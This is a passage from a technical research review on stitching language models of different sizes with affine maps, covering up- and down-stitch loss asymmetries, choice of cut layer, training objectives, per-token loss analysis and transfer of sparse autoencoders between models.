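With perfect maps, the up-stitch's loss would rise from L_B (the large model's loss) to L_A (the small model's) as the cut moved up, while the down-stitch's loss would fall from L_A to L_B. Measured relative to each stitch's target model, the up-stitch's disadvantage would grow from 0 to a maximum of 2(L_A − L_B). The measured disadvantage is 0.24 nats for Pythia, against a maximum of 0.92; 0.03 for GPT-2, against 0.60; and 0.71 for Gemma 2, against 0.32. Gemma 2's disadvantage is more than twice its maximum, so its late cut can't be the whole explanation.

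In practice the maps work worst at the bottom of the model, where Baek and colleagues found the embedding layer extremely hard to stitch to any other part. An embedding table stores a separate vector for each token, and one affine map has far too few parameters to translate tens of thousands of such vectors unless the two tables are already closely related.

At a middle cut, both models' computation matters, and some steps may run in neither half or in both. It is less clear where the middle ends. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and measured the effect on later computation. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction at the current token but, except for a few layers at the very top, barely affected later tokens. They conclude that the second half mainly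 refines predictions. If Gemma 2 works similarly, a small model cut at 77% of its depth has already formed most of its prediction, and the large model's last nine blocks can do little more than adjust it.

### One pair of layers can't suit both directions

Chen and colleagues chose a layer of the small model, used SVCCA to match it to a layer of the large model, and cut at that pair for both the up-stitch and the down-stitch.

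The choice of layers can favour one direction. An up-stitch benefits from leaving the small model late and entering the large model early, because it then skips no steps. A down-stitch using the same two layers leaves the large model early and enters the small one late, so it does skip steps. The table gives the sum of the fractions of each model's blocks that a stitched model runs, so 100% means one full model's worth of depth.

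| Pair | Depth run by the up-stitch | Depth run by the down-stitch | Up-stitch's raw loss minus down-stitch's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 117% | 83% | −0.22 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 108% | 92% | −0.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 98% | 102% | +0.55 |

In each pair, the direction that runs more depth has the lower raw loss. Three pairs are too few to separate the effect of depth from the other differences between the pairs, and the size of the loss difference doesn't correspond to the size of the depth difference. If depth is the cause, moving the large model's cut upward while the small model's stays fixed should help the down-stitch and hurt the up-stitch, which is easy to check.

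Repeating steps seems to raise the loss less than skipping them. Baek and colleagues trained linear stitches for many pairs of layers and plotted the loss for each. A state from the middle of one model worked reasonably well at most layers of the other, but the loss rose when it entered at a late layer. They could even join layers 0–15 of Pythia 410M to layers 2–23 of Pythia 1.4B, which repeats much of the early processing.

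Another way to choose the pair of layers is to match their relative depth, as results from Csordás and colleagues suggest. They fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B, and measured the prediction error relative to the size of the larger model's state. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more steps. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, many of them should have been hard to predict from the smaller model. By the relative-depth rule, Chen and colleagues' cuts in Pythia 160M and GPT-2 medium both come two blocks early. But Csordás and colleagues only mapped from the smaller model to the larger one, and they measured prediction error, so their experiment doesn't show which pair gives the lowest stitched loss.

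The exact layer may not matter much for some uses. Vitenko moved a steering direction from Qwen3 1.7B into Qwen3 8B and tried layers 18 to 30 of the larger model. Layers 22 to 30 gave similar results, but steering at layer 18 was too weak.

Similarity scores are a shaky basis for choosing the cut layer. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten copies each of two kinds of image classifier from different seeds, then tested whether various scores could match each layer with its counterpart in another copy. For the vision transformers, a weighted form of CCA was right 8.3% of the time, the same as guessing among twelve blocks. Linear CKA was right 35% of the time. The study didn't include SVCCA itself, and a layer chosen by one of these scores could stitch well even if it isn't the exact counterpart.

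*KLAS* gives more direct evidence by testing how well each score predicts the result of a stitch. It attaches a small classifier to every block and trains it to predict the answer from that block's state. It then scores a cut by the KL divergence between the source and target blocks' classifier outputs, divided by how much the target's next block changes its own classifier's output. For stitched image models, this score correlated at 0.84 with the drop in accuracy from the target, compared with 0.42 for the mean squared difference between states and 0.28 for CKA.

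When Llama 3.2 1B was joined to Llama 3.2 3B, the *KLAS* cuts gave ROUGE-1 scores 0.017 and 0.014 higher than cuts chosen by counting layers, with slightly fewer parameters. So the cut matters somewhat, even when later training can recover some of the lost quality. The gains are small, though, and the benchmark has only about 800 questions.

### Reading one model through another's output head

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana tested the extreme case of a late cut. They ran the whole source model, mapped its final states into the target's space, and used the target's unembedding to choose each token. They fitted the affine maps by ridge regression on 4,000 training examples and matched tokens by their positions in the text, so they could pair models with different tokenizers. They measured accuracy on MMLU.

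| Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Weaker source, stronger head | Stronger source, weaker head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 42 | 58 | 36 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 70 | 28 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Llama 3 8B | 22 | 58 | 20 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2.5 7B | 22 | 70 | 21 | 68 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 70 | 48 | 68 |

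Llama 3.2 1B scores 42% on its own and 36% through Llama 3 8B's head. In the opposite direction, the 8B model scores 58% both on its own and through the 1B model's head. No mapped model scores higher than its source, as the argument about top cuts predicts, and every stronger source scores higher than the weaker model whose head it uses.

In the last row, Llama 3 8B is slightly larger and wider than Qwen2.5 7B but scores lower. Mapping the larger model into the smaller one loses 10 points relative to the source, and mapping the smaller into the larger loses 2. In this pair, at least, the gap depends on which model scores higher, and parameter count predicts it incorrectly.

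Each score comes from 100 questions, so its standard error is about 5 points. The drop from 42 to 36 could easily be noise, while the drop from 42 to 28 is harder to dismiss. The 270M model scores no better than the 25% expected from guessing, so it has no skill to lose, and the two upward results for it provide little evidence.

A map trained to reproduce the 1B model's states keeps the 8B model's answers, even though imitation usually limits a down-stitch to its target's level. The likely reason is that the map works as a dictionary between output spaces. The models agree on most easy tokens, so the regression learns which direction in each space stands for a given token. A single matrix is too small to also store which questions the 1B model gets wrong.

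Answering MMLU only requires picking one of four letters. Writing text is harder, and small sources fail at it almost completely when stitched. Two language models graded replies to 100 instructions on a scale of 1 to 10. Replies from Llama 3.2 1B through Llama 3 8B's head scored 1.83, even though the two models have identical tokenizers. Gemma 3 270M scored between 1.00 and 1.06 with every target, compared with 3.40 on its own, and Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 4.00 to 1.18 through Llama 3 8B's head. These sources score far lower stitched than alone, so their own weakness can't explain the whole loss.

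None of the generation tests uses one of these small models as the target, so they don't measure an asymmetry for such pairs. Among larger models, direction matters for some pairs but not others. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B score 4.31 in one direction and 4.43 in the other. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, scores 4.13 through Qwen2.5 14B's head, but Qwen2.5 14B scores only 1.86 through Mistral Nemo's. Tokenizer overlap can't explain that difference because it is the same in both directions. Neither can a rule that larger sources do better.

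### Why middle cuts work in some studies and fail in others

Gorbett and Jana also moved the cut down through Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the accuracy collapsed.

| Position of the cut | Qwen → Llama, % correct | Llama → Qwen, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the depth | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 0 |
| One block before the end | 67 | 0 |
| After the last block | 70 | 58 |

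They base their claim that only the final one or two layers are compatible on this collapse. That claim appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that middle cuts work. The two studies differ in several respects, and Baek and colleagues' experiments fall partway between them.

| | Chen and colleagues | *Ventriloquist LLMs*, depth test | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Same family | Qwen with Llama | Same family, and Mistral with Llama |
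| Tokenizers | Shared | Different, but 92.5% of tokens match | Shared within a family |
| Training text | Web pages | 4,000 MMLU questions | The Pile, a mixed text collection |
| Training objective | Reconstruction error, with round trips | Reconstruction error | Next-token loss |
| Test | Next-token loss | Generated answers to 100 questions | Next-token loss |
| Target's blocks above the cut | Run | Not mentioned | Run |

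The last row may explain most of the conflict. Gorbett and Jana describe generating answers "through the target LM head" and never mention running the target's remaining blocks. If the mapped middle state went straight to the output head, even a perfect map would fail, because the head can't decode the target's own middle states either. When Csordás and colleagues applied Llama 3.1 70B's output head to its own intermediate states, the predictions came close to the model's final ones only in the second half of the layers. The zero scores also fit this explanation. They are far below the 25% expected from guessing because the mapped models produced fragments of rare words and never reached an answer letter.

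They also report a puzzling fitting residual of about 10⁻¹² at every depth, which they take to mean that the map fits the training pairs to machine precision. A linear map with a few thousand inputs can't fit 1.55 million pairs of states that closely unless one model's states are an exact linear function of the other's. The residual more likely measures how accurately the computer solved the regression equations. It doesn't show that the middle layers fit well and then failed at the output.

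Differences in family and tokenizer probably matter less. Baek and colleagues joined Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B at 60% of their depth, using a linear stitch trained on next-token loss, and published a sample of the stitched model's fluent text. So at least one pair of independent models can be stitched well below the last layer. However, their loss plots compare stitched models with the average of the two original models' losses, so a stitched model "slightly worse" than that average could still be clearly worse than the better original.

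A useful check would be to apply Qwen2.5 7B's output head to the model's own state one block before the end. If that also gave 0%, the asymmetry in the fourth row of the accuracy table would come from Qwen's last block, not from Llama's states. Gorbett and Jana suggest instead that a map into a wider space is more forgiving than a map into a narrower one.

### Matching states, matching outputs, or predicting the answer

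*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to fit a stitch. Direct matching fits the mapped state to the target's own state at the cut, as Chen and colleagues do. Task loss matching trains the map to do well on the task when its output passes through the target's frozen upper layers.

Training on the task loss gives the map more freedom, which can lead to bad solutions. Balogh and Jelasity inserted a stitch between every pair of layers within a single image network, where each layer should match itself best. Direct matching always gave this result, but stitches trained on the task loss did so only 64% of the time for a convolutional network and 24% for a vision transformer, even though their training started from the direct-matching solution. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to recognise states unlike those the layer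 normally receives. They concluded that task-loss training tends to produce such states, which still lead the upper layers to the right answers.

A low loss from a stitch trained this way therefore shows that the target's upper layers can be made to predict well, but it is weaker evidence that the two models represent text alike. An unfamiliar state may not matter to someone who wants a working model, but it is a problem for someone moving a probe or a steering vector, because those tools depend on the target's normal coordinates.

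Direct matching has the opposite weakness of penalising errors in directions the later layers ignore, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out. The paper proposes training the stitched model to reproduce the target's activations at every layer from the cut up to the one before the output.

Mai and colleagues tested a simpler version on image models that matches only the target's final features. They compared it with matching at the cut and with training on the labels of a satellite-image classification task. The table gives accuracy after all the stitches had some training on labels, starting from three different maps. Each model has 24 layers.

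| Starting map | DINOv2 → SigLIP 2, cut after layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 22 | SigLIP 2 → DINOv2, cut after layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 38.7 | 58.3 | 70.1 |
| Matched at the cut | 33.1 | 59.3 | 70.3 | 35.8 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| Matched at the final features | 51.7 | 61.1 | 71.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 72.2 |

The objective matters much more at an early cut than at a late one. With the cut after layer 2, the choice of starting map changes accuracy by 27 points in one direction and 18 in the other. At layer 22, the differences are about 2 or 3 points. Mai and colleagues think early cuts are hard because the training signal must pass back through many frozen layers before it reaches the only trainable part. Matching the final features also kept the states at the cut about as close to the target model's own states as matching them directly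 did, so it improved accuracy without moving to unfamiliar states.

Language models may be less affected by this weak signal, because they get a target token at every position, whereas an image classifier gets one label per picture. Baek and colleagues trained their linear stitches on next-token loss alone. The image experiments also used a small neural network as the stitch, not an affine map.

The form of the map can matter as much as the objective. Behnam and colleagues report that purely linear maps between two models' key-value caches "degrade sharply". Their map starts as a linear one fitted by a formula, then adds a nonlinear correction whose strength grows from 0.001 during training. Caches aren't residual streams, but the result suggests that some of the loss in stitching may come from the map rather than from what the source has failed to compute.

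Training more than the stitching layer can even reverse which direction works better. In *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023), which trains the original models along with the stitches, running a small image model first and a large one second was more stable and more accurate than the reverse. *Stitched ViTs are Flexible Vision Backbones* (2023) found that some of those small-to-large combinations were less accurate than the small model alone, despite doing more computation. In *ReStNet* (2025), which trains the stitching layer, large-to-small worked better on CIFAR-10. A large-to-small network with 12.2 million parameters reached 95.1% accuracy, while a small-to-large one with 20.0 million reached 92.0%.

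A plausible explanation is that the large model's upper blocks can learn to compensate for a weak source if they are trained, so the quality of the source's state matters more when they are frozen. Chen and colleagues freeze everything except the map, so ReStNet is the closer comparison.

### The self-stitch control

A stitch trained on a task adds trainable parameters, which can improve a model without help from a second one. Mai and colleagues' self-stitched models had the same stitch layer, position, loss and data as the mixed ones. The mixed models still did better at every cut tested, so extra capacity and adaptation to the satellite images don't account for all of the gain.

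The control measures something different under each objective. For a stitch trained on reconstruction error, any loss that a self-stitch adds comes from imperfect training, as in Brown and colleagues' control. For a stitch trained on next-token loss, the self-stitch might lower the model's loss, because a new affine layer can adapt GPT-2 medium to OpenWebText. The fair measure of excess loss is then

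excess = loss of the stitched model − loss of the target stitched to itself

Without this subtraction, a loss-trained stitch's measured performance would be inflated by the amount its map gained from fitting the test domain. This gain could also differ between directions, since a small model probably benefits more from a little extra training than a large one. Baek and colleagues used the original models' average loss as their baseline, which doesn't correct for either problem.

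### Can a better source improve the target?

Bansal and colleagues found that replacing an image network's lower layers with those of a wider network, or of one trained on more images, reduced its error. They trained the stitching layers on the classification task.

The results for language models depend on where the models are cut. At the last layer, a stronger source easily beats the weaker model whose output head it uses, even though Gorbett and Jana trained their maps only to match states. At middle cuts, all three of Chen and colleagues' down-stitches are worse than their targets. Tedeschini's down-stitches were trained on next-token prediction and were also worse than their targets, but they joined models from different families and passed through sparse autoencoders. The missing experiment is a down-stitch within one family, cut in the middle and trained on next-token loss, with a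 self-stitch as its baseline. If it beat the small model, the imitation objective would explain Chen and colleagues' result.

### What squared error rewards

Reconstruction error adds up the errors in all of the target's directions. If the map explains a fraction R²_k of the variance v_k in direction k, then

total error = sum over k of v_k (1 − R²_k)

Directions with a large variance therefore dominate the total. In some models, activations along a few directions are enormous. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations reach absolute values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and are also very large in the GPT-2 models, but reach only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B and OLMo. In models with these outliers, one or two directions can explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers.

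Suppose a target has one outlier coordinate with a variance of 10,000 and 1,000 ordinary coordinates with a variance of 1 each. A map that explains 99% of the outlier's variance and nothing else leaves an error of 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, out of a total variance of 11,000. It explains 90% of the total variance but captures none of the ordinary coordinates.

This makes reconstruction error a poor score, but not necessarily a poor objective. Each of the target's coordinates has its own column in the matrix P and its own entry in b. Plain least squares fits each coordinate separately, so fitting the outlier better doesn't worsen the fit to the other 1,000 coordinates.

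Two other parts of Chen and colleagues' recipe create competition between dimensions. The round-trip penalty passes the large model's state through the small model's narrower space, where directions with more variance get priority. They also clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its total size exceeds a limit, so a batch with a huge error in one coordinate shrinks the updates for all the others.

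Squared error also pulls the mapped states towards the average. Suppose a coordinate of the large state is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the small state doesn't determine which it is. The map with the lowest error outputs 0, a value the target's blocks have never received. In general, the mapped state's variance in direction k is R²_k times the real variance. A map fitted by direct matching can therefore also produce states unfamiliar to the target's blocks.

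This could explain why the round-trip penalty helps. Adding a penalty can't lower the best reconstruction error on the training data, yet Chen and colleagues found that the penalty improved fidelity. Two maps that both shrink a direction can't undo each other, so the penalty pushes them towards keeping that direction's full scale. In the earlier worked example, the regression's multiplier of 0.8 gives an output variance of 3.2 where the real variance is 4, and the penalty pushes the output variance back up.

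The value α = 1 was chosen as a good balance between five losses: the up-stitch, the down-stitch, both round trips, and the large model with a sparse autoencoder moved up from the small one. The best α for the up-stitch alone could differ, and using a separate α for each direction might narrow or widen the gap between them.

### Testing the explanations on Gemma 2

Gemma 2's up-stitch has 0.92 nats of excess loss. A late cut can account for 0.16 nats of that, the difference in loss between the two intact models. It can't explain the other 0.76 unless the last six blocks of the 2-billion-parameter model do something essential that the larger model does before its own cut.

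One possible explanation is that the large model is unusually sensitive to errors. The table shows the rough sensitivity test from the down-stitches, repeated with the autoencoders that Chen and colleagues moved from the small models to the large ones.

| Large model | Variance the moved autoencoder leaves unexplained | Rise in loss | Up-stitch's excess loss | Unexplained variance with the same cost |
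|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.52 | 2.16 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Gemma 2 9B is the most tolerant of the three, so sensitivity doesn't look like the cause of the gap. If the up map's errors resemble the autoencoder's, the map must miss almost half of the variance in the 9B model's states. This estimate is rough, because the scaling is crude for errors this large and outlier coordinates can distort the fractions. Amplification by later blocks is also an unlikely cause, because only nine blocks follow the cut and Mai and colleagues found the problem mainly at early cuts.

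Outlier coordinates alone don't explain it either, since GPT-2 has them and has the best up-stitch of the three pairs. A more specific explanation involving the start token fits better. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes these outliers as occurring in a fixed coordinate at the start token, and found that models of 160 and 290 million parameters rebuilt them even when the architecture gave the models a separate channel for their answers. Gemma models normally begin every text with a special start token, and Chen and colleagues excluded special tokens when they trained the maps. The up map may therefore turn that token's state into one the 9B model has never encountered, and every later token can attend to that position.

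The other Gemma 2 results count somewhat against this. The down map had the same gap in its training, yet Gemma 2's down-stitch has the smallest excess loss of the three pairs. The round trip from the small model to the large one and back adds only 0.01 nats of loss. The up map could still turn the marker's state into one that the down map can convert back but the large model can't use.

Poor fitting is another possible explanation. The Gemma 2 maps were trained on at most 23 million pairs of states, a quarter as many as the others, because the samples were 128 tokens long. Their matrices have about ten times as many entries as GPT-2's. The pairs are plenty of data for a regression, but gradient descent may not have run for enough steps. Solving the least-squares problem directly would settle this with little compute. Balogh and Jelasity fitted their maps that way, as did Vitenko.

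Two further runs would separate the remaining causes. The first would give the 9B model its own state at the start marker and mapped states everywhere else, which would test the special-token explanation. The second would continue training the up map on next-token loss, starting from the matched version, which would show how much of the loss a better affine map could remove. If the loss stayed well above the 2B model's 2.52 nats after both, the 2B model's state at that layer would have to be missing something that its own last six blocks supply and the 9B model's last nine don't.

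## Which tokens carry the extra loss

A stitched model's loss is an average over as many as 512,000 tokens, and different patterns can produce the same average. An up-stitch might do slightly worse than the large model on every token, which would suggest that the map is generally inaccurate. Or it might match the large model on most of the text and fail badly on a few names and technical terms, which would suggest that the small model hasn't computed something specific.

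### Splitting the average

For each token t, subtract the target model's loss from the stitched model's:

excess(t) = ℓ_stitched(t) − ℓ_target(t)

The next step is to sort the tokens into groups, such as rare and common words, and average the excess loss within each group. Each group contributes its share of the tokens times its average excess loss, and these contributions add up to the average excess loss over all tokens.

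Suppose both models have a loss of 2.5 nats on 90% of tokens. On the other 10%, the small model's loss is 6 and the large model's is 3. The table also includes two hypothetical up-stitches. One makes the same predictions as the small model, and the other adds 0.3 nats to the large model's loss on every token.

| Tokens | Small model | Large model | Up-stitch limited by the small model | Up-stitch with an even error |
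|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 90% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Hard 10% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Average | 2.85 | 2.55 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Both up-stitches have a loss 0.3 nats higher than the large model's. In the first, all of the extra loss comes from a tenth of the text. In the second, easy tokens account for 0.27 of the 0.3 nats because there are so many of them.

Excess loss can be negative on some tokens, so it helps to sum the positive and negative values separately. Comparing the GPT-2 up-stitch with GPT-2 small this way would show whether they nearly tie because their predictions are similar or because the positive and negative values cancel.

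The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the differences are. It is 0 when every token contributes equally and approaches 1 when a few tokens contribute everything. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) applies it to the disagreement between a base model and a reasoning model, and finds that a tiny fraction of tokens accounts for most of the disagreement. In the table, the first up-stitch's excess loss has a Gini coefficient of 0.9 and the second's has 0. The coefficient is hard to interpret when some values are negative, so for real stitches it would be better to apply it to each token's KL divergence from the target, which is never negative.

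Grouping tokens by the large model's own loss can bias the result, because the lowest-loss group will include tokens that model predicted well partly by chance, and any other model will look worse on them. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which compares two models trained from initial weights of different sizes, reduces this problem by ranking tokens by the average of the two models' losses. Tokens can also be grouped by properties of the text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explain up to 98% of the variance in models' word-level behaviour.

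Chen and colleagues' test sets are probably large enough to measure the extra loss on small groups of tokens. A group with 1% of the Pythia or GPT-2 test tokens would have about 5,000 tokens. If the extra loss had a standard deviation of 2 nats across those tokens, the group's average would have a standard error of about 0.03 nats, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

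### Where larger models do better

No published study appears to report a stitched language model's loss by token. Chen and colleagues give only average loss over their test text. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of intact models of different sizes, which show which tokens should carry the most extra loss in an up-stitch if the small model's weaker predictions cause it.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, compared the loss of large and small models by word frequency in four families, including the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Chen and colleagues stitched. Their texts, chosen to study how well models predict human reading times, were about 120,000 words of stories, newspaper editorials, a novel and short passages. They divided the words into five equal groups by frequency. The gap between large and small models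 was widest on the rarest fifth and much narrower on the others. Pythia models of every size predicted about equally well for about the first 2,000 of their 143,000 training steps, and the gap appeared only after that.

They also tested whether larger models do better on rare words because they use more of the preceding text. When they shortened the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, every Pythia model got worse at predicting rare words, especially the larger ones. But the larger models still did better with only nine tokens, so they seem to have learned both longer-range associations and stronger local ones. An up-stitch could lose both advantages if the large model computes these associations below the cut.

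The results are per word, though, and rare words often consist of several tokens whose losses add up. The gap per token on rare words is therefore smaller than the gap per word, so a test on stitches should report both.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each test token's loss as a function of model size. The loss on a token tended to stay flat, drop over a narrow range of sizes, and then stay flat again. If that holds for the stitched pairs, most of the gap between two models comes from tokens whose loss drops at sizes between theirs, rather than from tokens that both models or neither have learned.

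The earlier paper *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) found that some tokens improved in one drop at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes. It also warned that without repeated training runs, apparent drops could be noise. Wang and colleagues' curves allow only one drop per token, so they can't rule out smaller improvements at other sizes. The loss gap between two real models is probably spread over more tokens than in the example above, though still unevenly.

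Wang and colleagues also found that a model learns tokens from books, papers and general web text early in training, then mathematics, and then reasoning, question answering and code. It learns rare tokens and tokens that need a long context late, and Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones. Tokens may not benefit from a larger model in the same order, although the results on rare words and long contexts agree with what Oh and colleagues found for model size.

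The ranking of domains is less certain. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters on 7.6 million tokens that the larger model wrote. The two models' top choices for the next token differed at 10.8% of positions.

| Type of text | Positions where the top choices differ | Positions where the difference changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
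| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |

In the table, the models disagree most on question answering, about twice as much as on code, which Wang and colleagues' model learned last. Fu and colleagues also found that rare tokens were more likely to change the meaning. But the larger model wrote the text, which biases the comparison in its favour, and two models can agree on the top choice while giving it very different probabilities. The table therefore shows where the models disagree but not how much loss each type of text contributes.

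The hardest tokens may contribute little to the extra loss. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* sorted tokens into ten groups by difficulty and found that the better model gained most on fairly hard tokens. The hardest ones were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. The two models differed in initialisation, not size, but the same logic applies to a stitch. An up-stitch can't lose much on a token that the large model also gets wrong, so its extra loss may be largest on fairly hard tokens rather than the hardest.

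### Text the stitch never saw

OpenWebText is mostly ordinary web writing, so Chen and colleagues' averages give little weight to code or other languages. The probes and steering vectors they moved between models also did badly on code and on less common languages. Part of the loss on such text could come from the map, which was trained on few examples of it, rather than from the small model.

*NinaXander* measured how much unfamiliar text can increase the loss. It joined two models of equal width and depth, the recurrent model RWKV-4-Raven-7B and the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, with a small neural network as the stitch. The training text was Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. Converting the reported perplexities to nats gives these excess losses over the target model, for cuts after the first five of 32 blocks.

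| Direction | Alpaca | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV → Pythia | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Pythia → RWKV | 0.12 | 1.38 |

The excess loss is 8 to 12 times as large on the unfamiliar text. An affine map fitted on WikiText itself reduced the Pythia-to-RWKV figure from 1.38 to 0.65 nats. Therefore, much of the loss in that direction came from the stitch's training data. In the other direction, an affine map fitted on WikiText was no better than the original stitch. Unfamiliar text can thus affect the two directions differently, though width and depth can't explain the difference here.

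### Special tokens and chat templates

The stitches were not trained on special tokens, and attention can spread an error at one token to ordinary words later in the text. A per-token breakdown of the loss could therefore fail to show where the error starts.

For the Gemma 2 pair, the extra loss may come from the start-of-text token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found extreme activations in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B when the input included this token, and none when it didn't. Leaving it out also made the models' predictions worse. Giving the target its own state at that token, as suggested earlier, would show how much the token contributes to the extra loss.

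Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, ran a very similar experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They fed the base model's middle-layer states into the chat model's upper layers, without any learned map, and measured how far the predictions moved from the chat model's. Then they restored the chat model's states only at the template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. This removed about half of the divergence near the start of the response. They also found that 40% of the features specific to the chat model fire mainly on template tokens.

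This makes one of Chen and colleagues' conjectures more plausible. They stitched the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and moved steering vectors between them that were meant to make a model follow formatting instructions. The moved vectors never did better than vectors built on the receiving model, and those moved from the small model to the large one were generally weak. Chen and colleagues computed each vector from the last token of the prompt, which comes after several template tokens. They suspect that the stitch translates the template tokens badly because those tokens don't occur in OpenWebText.

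Minder and colleagues show that the states at template tokens matter, but they don't show that the stitch gets them wrong. Chen and colleagues mention a simpler explanation. Some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, so the steering vectors were probably noisy before anyone moved them. Retraining the stitch on chat-formatted text would separate the two explanations. If the moved vectors stayed just as weak, unfamiliar template tokens would not be the main problem.

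### What a direct test should find

If missing computation explains the up-stitch's excess loss, that loss should be largest on tokens where the large model most outperforms the small one, especially rare words and words that need a long context. For GPT-2, the excess in each group of tokens should roughly equal the gap between the intact models, since the two average 0.31 and 0.30 nats. The Pythia and Gemma 2 up-stitches lose another 0.39 and 0.76 nats beyond that gap. This additional loss could fall on any tokens, but an even spread would suggest that the map is generally inaccurate.

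The small model's weaker predictions could not be the main cause of the excess loss if the excess were about the same in every group of tokens, including groups where the two intact models predict equally well. The groups need to be chosen in advance, because plotting each token's excess against the gap between the intact models' losses would subtract the large model's loss from both quantities, which alone would create a correlation. With Pythia, a second 160M model trained from another seed could be used to measure the gap instead.

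Even if the extra loss were concentrated on rare words, the cause could be the maps rather than the small model's state. The maps minimise the average error over all tokens, so they may fit the states of common words better. The large → small → large round trip is a control for this because it uses both maps but starts from the large model's state. If its extra loss fell on the same rare words, the maps could be responsible. If the round trip did well on those words and the up-stitch did badly, the problem would lie in the small model's state.

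The prediction for the down-stitch is nearly the reverse. The target is the small model, which already predicts rare words poorly, so most of the extra loss should fall on words it predicts well. The larger source might even help on some rare words. For example, the Gemma 2 down-stitch's excess of 0.21 nats could come from loss rising by 0.4 nats on 90% of tokens and falling by 1.5 nats on the rest. If the excess were instead largest on rare words, the down map would probably be translating their states badly. If no group of tokens had lower loss than in the small model alone, there would be little reason to think the average hides a gain from the larger source.

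## Which features cross in each direction

The loss on each token shows where a stitched model predicts badly, but not what information its state is missing at those tokens. To examine the states directly, Chen and colleagues moved sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes. Only some features kept their role in the other model.

### Rewriting a sparse autoencoder for the larger model

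A sparse autoencoder on the small model computes

f(x) = σ(x W_e + b_e)

SAE(x) = f(x) W_d + b_d

Here f(x) is the list of feature activations, and σ sets all but the strongest activations to zero. Column i of W_e is the direction that detects feature i. Row i of W_d is the direction the feature writes back into the state.

To use this autoencoder on a large-model state y, Chen and colleagues map y down, run the autoencoder, and map the result up. Both maps are affine, so the three steps collapse into one new autoencoder:

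up(SAE(down(y))) = σ(y W_e′ + b_e′) W_d′ + b_d′

W_e′ = P↓ W_e and b_e′ = b↓ W_e + b_e

W_d′ = W_d P↑ and b_d′ = b_d P↑ + b↑

The down matrix converts the encoder directions, which detect features, and the up matrix converts the decoder directions, which write them. The bias vectors only add a constant offset. The new matrices have rank at most d_A, so the transferred autoencoder works within a subspace of the large model's space with at most d_A dimensions.

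| Pair | Variance unexplained, small model | Variance unexplained, moved to large model | Active features per token, before / after | Features that never fire, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 16 / 16 | 5.2% / 2.9% |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 32 / 32 | under 1% / under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 77.2 / 74.7 | 1.5% / 3.5% |

The unexplained variance doubles for Gemma and at least triples for the other two pairs, but almost all the features still fire. This means little for Pythia and GPT-2, because their autoencoders always keep the 16 or 32 strongest features. The Gemma autoencoder has a threshold for each feature, and nearly as many features pass their thresholds after the states are mapped down, so the mapped states must have roughly the right scale.

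Swapping the two maps in the same formulas would transfer a large model's autoencoder to a small model. The rank limit would not restrict the result, because the small model's space has only d_A dimensions. Chen and colleagues report only transfers from small to large models, so their autoencoder results can't be used to compare the two directions.

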